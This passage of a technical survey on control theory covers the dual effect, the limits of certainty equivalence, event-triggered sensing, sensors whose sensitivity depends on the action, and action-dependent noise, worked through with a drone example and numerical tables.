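Tottori and Kobayashi compare this pattern with two perceptual experiments by Gaia Tavoni, Joshua Gold and colleagues, published in 2022 as *Human inference reflects a normative balance of complexity and accuracy*. Participants inferred hidden properties of a changing environment from noisy observations, and the researchers measured how much they relied on working memory and how flexibly they adapted their strategies as the uncertainty varied. People used more complex strategies when uncertainty was moderate than when it was very low or very high. Tottori and Kobayashi add that people shifted toward memoryless strategies as the environment became more volatile, a shift their model also reproduces.

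The agreement is only qualitative, since Tottori and Kobayashi did not fit their model to the human data. Tavoni and colleagues had also predicted the pattern from a different theory, in which accuracy improves less and less as strategies become more complex. The experiments therefore support the idea that memory is most useful at moderate uncertainty, but they do not show that noisy, costly memory is the reason or that people switch abruptly.

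### Estimating a target and chasing it

The pattern changes when the agent has to act on what it estimates. In *Theory for Optimal Estimation and Control under Resource Limitations*, Tottori and Kobayashi (2024) replaced the cell's estimation task with one in which the agent tries to stay close to a randomly moving target. The state is the distance between them, and the objective penalizes that distance, the agent's movements and its memory actions. The optimal strategy still switches abruptly between ignoring memory and using it. But once the sensor is poor enough that using memory is optimal, making the sensor worse never makes the memoryless strategy optimal again.

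In the estimation task, the hidden quantity returns toward zero by itself, so an agent that ignores its readings makes a limited error. In the chase, an agent that stops responding loses the target and its cost grows without limit, so even very weak evidence is worth remembering. The drone in the running example faces the same problem.

The memoryless strategy can still return when the target moves more violently, provided that the sensor is good. Old readings are then little help in locating the target, while the latest one locates it accurately. The resource ratio from the estimation task no longer summarizes the problem, because the weights on distance and movement affect the switch differently. The cost and noise of memory still seem to matter mainly through their product, so halving the noise has about the same effect on the switch as halving the cost.

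## What if the agent decides how much to learn as it goes along?

The designs so far, from the frugal filter to the cell's noisy memory, fix the rules of inference before the task begins. An agent could instead decide at each moment whether a message is worth sending, or act to improve its next reading. If its actions then affect how uncertain it will be later, the proof of separation no longer applies.

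### The dual effect

In 1961 Alexander Feldbaum described controllers whose actions both steer the system and help the controller learn about it. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, defined this dual effect precisely. The control has no dual effect of second order if, for the same gusts and sensor errors, the covariance of the estimation error is the same whatever the past actions were. The proof of separation showed that this is true of LQG control.

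Bar-Shalom and Tse also distinguished passively adaptive controllers, which use whatever they happen to learn, from actively adaptive ones, which take account of what their present actions will allow them to learn later. Active adaptation is possible only if there is a dual effect. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976), they applied these ideas to linear systems with unknown coefficients. A controller is probing when it pushes harder than it needs to in order to see how the system responds, and cautious when it pushes more gently because it is unsure of the response.

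The 1974 paper's main theorem covers linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, noise that is independent from step to step, and any sensor, linear or nonlinear. According to the theorem, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order.

Only the "if" half is correct. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. In a version with D = E = 1, the drone's position starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and a gust adds another 1 to the variance. The sensor reports nothing at the first step, and at the second it reports only whether the drone is to the left or right of its post. If the drone does not push at the first step, this report lowers the error variance from 2 to 0.73. If it pushes one unit to the right, the sensor will probably report "right", so the report is less informative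 and the error variance averages 0.94. The action therefore has a dual effect. But the first estimate is 0, so the certainty-equivalent action is 0, which is also the best action for learning. Certainty equivalence still holds for all cost weights.

Derpich and Yüksel replace the condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. The error covariance needs to be the same only across some set of policies that includes an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. Suppose a drone's sensor is perfect near the post and noisy far away, and the gusts have a maximum size. The ordinary regulator is still optimal if it always keeps the drone where the sensor is perfect, even though another policy could push the drone farther out and make its readings noisy.

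### Sensors that report only when something happens

The earlier argument that the drone gains nothing by revising its measurement schedule in flight relies on the drone deciding whether to take a reading before it knows the result. That assumption fails for an event-triggered sensor, which measures at every step but sends a message only when the measurement meets some condition. Sending fewer messages saves energy and leaves room on a shared radio channel.

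Suppose a ground station measures the drone's position with the usual noisy sensor and runs the Kalman filter. Each message to the drone costs c. Between messages, the drone predicts its own position from the last estimate it received and the actions it has taken since. The station can make the same prediction, so it can compute the gap between its estimate and the drone's, and it sends a message when that gap exceeds 1.5 units. The next table uses direct calculation to compare this rule with fixed schedules.

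| When the station sends | Share of steps with a message | Extra error variance | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100% | 0 | 4.00 + c |
| Every second step | 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 + 0.50c |
| Every fifth step | 20% | 2.00 | 6.00 + 0.20c |
| When the gap exceeds 1.5 | 22% | 0.48 | 4.48 + 0.22c |

The trigger controls the drone about as well as sending a message every second step, but uses fewer than half as many messages. Part of the benefit comes from the steps without a message, because silence implies that the drone's estimate is within 1.5 units of the station's. The control gain is −1/3 in every row.

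The gain stays the same because the station's trigger depends on the prediction error. A trigger that depends on the state itself behaves differently, as *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems* (Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) shows with a two-step example. The sensor sends the exact displacement if it is at least 0.5 and otherwise sends nothing. A push can move the system across that threshold, so the push can determine whether the controller gets a report.

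Suppose that in their example the coefficients, the gust variance and all the cost weights are 1, and the first report gives a displacement of 1. The certainty-equivalent push is −0.600. The best push is −0.573, because staying slightly farther to the right raises the chance of another report from 46.0 to 47.1 percent. The second and last action has the certainty-equivalent form, since no later decision could use a better estimate. The shift is small here, but the best control law now depends on the trigger. Over longer horizons the calculation becomes difficult, because each step without a report truncates the belief and leaves it non-Gaussian.

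Ramesh, Sandberg and Johansson (2012), in *Design of State-based Schedulers for a Network of Control Loops*, propose a way around this called the dual predictor. The sensor carries copies of the controller and its estimator, computes what the controller will predict if it receives nothing, and sends the state when the squared difference between the state and that prediction exceeds a threshold. The ground station in the example above uses the same rule. The actions appear in both the state and the prediction, so they cancel in the difference, and there is no dual effect. The rule treats positive and negative errors alike, so the absence of a message does not shift the mean of the belief, and the controller can continue its prediction. To keep its copy accurate, the sensor needs an acknowledgement whenever a message gets through.

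With such a trigger, the certainty-equivalent law is optimal, but Ramesh and colleagues point out that the whole design may not be, because a trigger outside this class might achieve a lower cost. They also state that certainty equivalence holds only if the trigger ignores past actions, but their proof uses the step from the 1974 theorem that Derpich and Yüksel later showed to be wrong.

They first simulated 20 control loops sharing one wireless network, using a simple trigger on the squared state and an ordinary regulator, a combination they describe as ad hoc. Compared with sending at every opportunity, this reduced the cost from 45.3 to 23.6 for systems with D = 1, from 10.0 to 8.3 for D = 0.75, and from 6.1 to 5.4 for D = 0.5. Sending less often reduced collisions, so each message was more likely to arrive. In a second simulation, with 20 identical systems and the dual predictor, the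 error stayed within the chosen threshold 94 percent of the time. The cost varied little around the best threshold, so a designer does not need to tune the threshold precisely.

### Designing the trigger and the controller together

Ramesh and colleagues concluded that optimal triggers and controllers are coupled. Molin and Hirche (2013), in *On the Optimality of Certainty Equivalence for Event-triggered Control Systems*, proved that the ordinary regulator's gain is optimal anyway, provided that the designer is free to choose the trigger as well. Their result holds under these assumptions:

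- The dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.
- The disturbances average zero, have finite variance and are independent of one another and of the starting state. They need not be Gaussian.
- The trigger knows everything the controller knows.
- The controller may change its action at every step, even when no message arrives.
- Messages carry a fixed price, or there is a limit on their number or on their average number.

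The trigger and the controller have different information, and Witsenhausen's counterexample shows that linear laws can be suboptimal when information is split. Molin and Hirche avoid this difficulty by rewriting the trigger. They start with any trigger and any control law. Because the trigger has access to the past actions, it can subtract their effect and work out the gusts. The same trigger can therefore be described as a rule about gusts alone, with the messages and actions unchanged. They then keep this rule and change only the control law. The messages no longer depend on the actions, so the estimation error does not either, and the usual proof shows that a = L ŝ is at least as good as the original law. Finally, they translate the rule back into one about the state, as it evolves under the new control law. The resulting pair performs at least as well as the original.

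The two results apply to different problems. When the trigger on the state is fixed, the controller can gain by steering the state so that it triggers a report. An engineer who can redesign the trigger can make it send the useful messages without any steering. *Value of Information in Feedback Control* (2018) describes Molin and Hirche's result as assuming a trigger that depends only on the noise and the starting state. In the 2013 proof, however, any trigger can be rewritten in this form, so the form doesn't restrict the choice of trigger.

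The theorem does not specify the trigger. For systems with one state component and symmetric noise, earlier work cited by Molin and Hirche shows that the best trigger is a symmetric threshold on the estimation error, so the rule in the drone example has the optimal form. As of 2013, nobody had proved this for systems with more state components. The theorem also fails if the actuator must hold its last value until the next message, because the controller then cannot apply L ŝ at every step.

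Several later results assume that the designer has already chosen the trigger. *Trade-Offs in Stochastic Event-Triggered Control* (2017) proves that certainty equivalence is still optimal under a trigger with a random element, and calculates the long-run control cost exactly. Bozkurt and colleagues apply their bound to more general systems, where the certainty-equivalent law is only a heuristic. The trigger keeps the controller's error below a fixed distance, which limits the loss. *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions* (2026) continues the comparison with periodic sampling for events on the control side of the loop.

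### Actions that change what the sensor can see

In event-triggered control, the designer can remove the dual effect by changing the trigger. Sometimes it is part of the physics. A robot hand learns the shape of an object by pressing on it, and a measuring instrument can alter the circuit it measures. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, studied the simplest model of this kind. The dynamics and cost are those of LQG control, but the observation is

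o = (c₀ + c₁ a) s + v

so the action sets the sensitivity of the sensor. The controller has to choose a before it sees o. The observation is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the state for a fixed action and linear in the action for a fixed state.

The Kalman filter is still exact, because the sensitivity is a known number once the controller has chosen an action. But the filter's error variance now depends on the actions, so the controller needs both the mean and the variance of its belief.

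The simplest counterexample has one state component and two actions. The second action is the last, so it follows the ordinary regulator. For the first, the part of the expected cost that depends on the choice is

α (a − a_LQG)² + γ / ((c₀ + c₁ a)² + κ)

The first term is the usual penalty for departing from the LQG action. The second is the cost of the uncertainty that remains after the reading, and it is largest when the sensitivity c₀ + c₁ a is zero. Here κ is the sensor noise variance divided by the initial error variance. The constants α and γ depend on the dynamics and the cost weights, and γ also depends on the sensor noise.

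In Sattar and colleagues' numerical example, D = 0.9, E = C_s = C_a = 1, Q = 0.01 and R = 0.09. The initial estimate is 0.1 with an error variance of 2, so the agent knows very little about the state, but its sensor could be quite accurate. These values give α = 2.405, γ = 0.0295 and κ = 0.045. If we choose c₁ = 2.405 and c₀ = 0.126, the LQG action of −0.053 makes the sensitivity exactly zero. The following figures are direct calculations.

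| First action | Sensor sensitivity | Penalty for departing from LQG | Cost of remaining uncertainty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.053 (LQG) | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 4.98 |
| −0.248 | −0.47 | 0.092 | 0.111 | 4.52 |
| 0.143 | 0.47 | 0.092 | 0.111 | 4.52 |

The LQG action is a local maximum of the cost. Any small departure from it, in either direction, makes the sensor's measurement informative and lowers the total cost. The cost has two equally low minima, one on each side of this maximum, so it is not convex.

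The two valleys also show why the best action cannot be an affine function of the estimate (linear plus a constant). When the estimate is slightly above 0.1, the LQG action shifts down and the lower valley is better, but when it is slightly below 0.1, the upper valley is better, so the best action jumps by 0.39 as the estimate passes 0.1. Sattar and colleagues prove the general result with algebra. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives a fifth-degree equation, which an affine law would have to satisfy for every estimate. Matching the highest powers shows that the law must be the LQG law, but the LQG law does not satisfy the rest of the equation.

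When the LQG action is far from the blind spot, the extra term hardly matters and the LQG law is close to optimal. But over many steps, a controller can drift toward the blind spot. In a 100-step simulation, a force moved an object and also set the sensitivity of its position sensor. Near the end, the LQG controller's force shrank toward zero, the sensor lost its sensitivity, and the filter's errors grew rapidly. In the extreme case, the sensor has c₀ = 0 and the initial estimate is 0, so the LQG controller never acts, never receives information, and keeps estimating 0.

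Sattar and colleagues give a condition meant to rule out such failures for every sequence of actions. It requires that the action-independent part of the sensor matrix still be enough to observe the whole state once its overlap with the action-dependent parts is removed. The condition as stated in April 2025 is not sufficient. Suppose two sensors measure two separate state components with sensitivities 1 + a and 1 − a, where the agent chooses a. The action-independent part has no overlap, in the paper's sense, with the action-dependent part, and it is enough to observe both components, so the condition holds. But an agent that keeps a at 1 never measures the second component, and if that component does not decay on its own, the estimation error grows without limit.

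The optimal law is unknown for more than two steps. Sattar and colleagues suggest searching directly over control policies. This search would be a heuristic because the cost can have several local minima.

### Noise that grows with the action

Actions can also affect uncertainty by adding noise. A muscle's force varies more the harder it contracts, with a standard deviation roughly proportional to the average force. *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Todorov, 2005) extends LQG control to cover this noise, along with sensor noise that grows with the state and internal noise that disturbs the estimate.

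Noise that depends on the action gives the control a dual effect, since after a hard push the agent is less sure where it is and should give more weight to the next reading. Todorov makes the problem manageable by requiring the designer to choose the filter gains in advance. He then alternates between computing the best control gains for a fixed filter, working backward in time, and the best filter gains for fixed control gains, working forward in time. Each pass is supposed to lower the expected cost, so the process should settle on a filter and a controller that are optimal for each other.

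Suppose each push of the drone adds an error whose standard deviation equals the size of the push. In the steady state, Todorov's control update becomes

L = −P / (6 + P + P + N), with P = −1/L and N = (1 − K)² / (1 − (1 − K)²)

The second P is the future cost of the extra displacement that the push noise causes, and N is the future cost of the extra estimation error. Starting from the ordinary filter gain of 0.50, the update gives L = −0.270. The best filter for that control gain has K = 0.528, and a second control update leaves L at −0.270. The drone pushes less firmly than it would under the ordinary regulator, whose gain is −0.333, and gives its readings slightly more weight. The average cost is 4.70, compared with 4.83 when the regulator's gain is used with the best fixed filter.

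Todorov applied the method to a model of reaching, in which a hand moves 10 centimetres in about 0.3 seconds. Faster movements ended less accurately, as they do in people. When he replaced the muscle noise with constant noise of the same average strength, the relation reversed. In numerical tests on other movement models and on randomly generated systems, the method converged quickly and he found no local minima. He also found that fixing the filter gains in advance made almost no difference in the control problems of interest. These findings come from simulations, and the resulting controller is optimal only among those that use such a filter.

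Damiani, Anzai and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise*, found a flaw in Todorov's derivation, which assumes that, for any given estimate, the true state equals that estimate on average. This is never exactly true, and internal noise makes the discrepancy much larger. A random fluctuation in the brain can push the estimate far upward without moving the arm, so an unusually large estimate tends to be too large. The estimate has the wrong scale, as it did with the drone's sluggish filter, but in the opposite direction.

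Damiani and colleagues instead track the means and covariances of the state and the estimate together, which gives the exact cost of any pair of linear gains. They then reduce that cost by gradient descent. The frugal method calculates its cost in much the same way. In a reaching task where internal noise made up 10 percent of the total noise, the new gains cut the cost by up to 90 percent. Without internal noise, as in the drone example, Todorov's assumption still fails, but the discrepancy is large only for large estimates. In that case, the estimate still meets the weaker condition of being uncorrelated with its error once his algorithm has converged. Gradient descent can still stop at a local minimum, and neither method covers nonlinear control laws that probe deliberately.

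### Deciding how long to compute

An agent can also improve an estimate by computing for longer with an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer it has so far. A drone that finds its position from camera images might use one, but gusts can move the drone while it computes a careful estimate. In *Co-design of anytime computation and robust control*, a 2015 conference paper, Pant, Mangharam and colleagues designed this kind of estimator together with the controller, so that the controller allows for both the delay and the error. Robust control protects against the worst error within some limit rather than minimizing the average cost, so such a design need not be optimal in the LQG sense.

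The running example shows when extra computing time is worthwhile. Suppose the drone processes one image at a time, and one step of processing gives a position with noise variance 32. It can also spend n steps on each image before starting the next. The table shows the average cost under two assumptions about how fast the noise variance falls as n increases.

| Steps per image | Cost if the variance falls as 1/n | Cost if the variance falls as 1/n² |
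|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.18 | 9.18 |
| 2 | 10.24 | 8.62 |
| 3 | 11.35 | 9.09 |

If doubling the processing time only halves the variance, the drone should always take the quick reading, because two quick readings contain as much information as one slow reading and the first arrives sooner. Longer processing helps only if accuracy improves faster than that, and even then only up to a point (two steps here). The control gain is always −1/3 because neither the delay nor the noise depends on the actions. For the same reason, the drone can choose the processing time before it takes off.

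*Computation-Communication Trade-offs and Sensor Selection in Real-time Estimation for Processing Networks* (2019) studies the estimation side of this problem for a network of sensors that process their data before sending it. It derives the exact optimal delay for a system with one state component and identical processing at every sensor. It also finds that adding sensors can make the estimate worse, because the state keeps changing while each sensor's data is processed.

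Often the agent cannot choose its computing time, because other programs use the same processor. *Anytime Control under Practical Communication Model* (Liu, Quevedo and colleagues, 2020) traces how research on anytime control dealt with this. The earliest method assumed the controller knows in advance how much time it will have, and updated as many state components as that time allowed. Later methods dropped this assumption, and the 2020 paper extended the approach to wireless links that lose messages at random.

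One of these methods, from *Sequence-based Anytime Control* (2013), uses spare processor time to calculate actions for several steps ahead, which the system can apply when the processor is busy. In one test, the available time was equally likely to be any fraction of a step, and each action took 0.3 of a step to calculate. The processor therefore could not calculate any actions in 30 percent of steps, but could calculate at least two in 40 percent. The paper proves that the loop remains stable under certain conditions and measures the improvement in cost by simulation. It does not claim that calculating future actions is the best use of the spare time.
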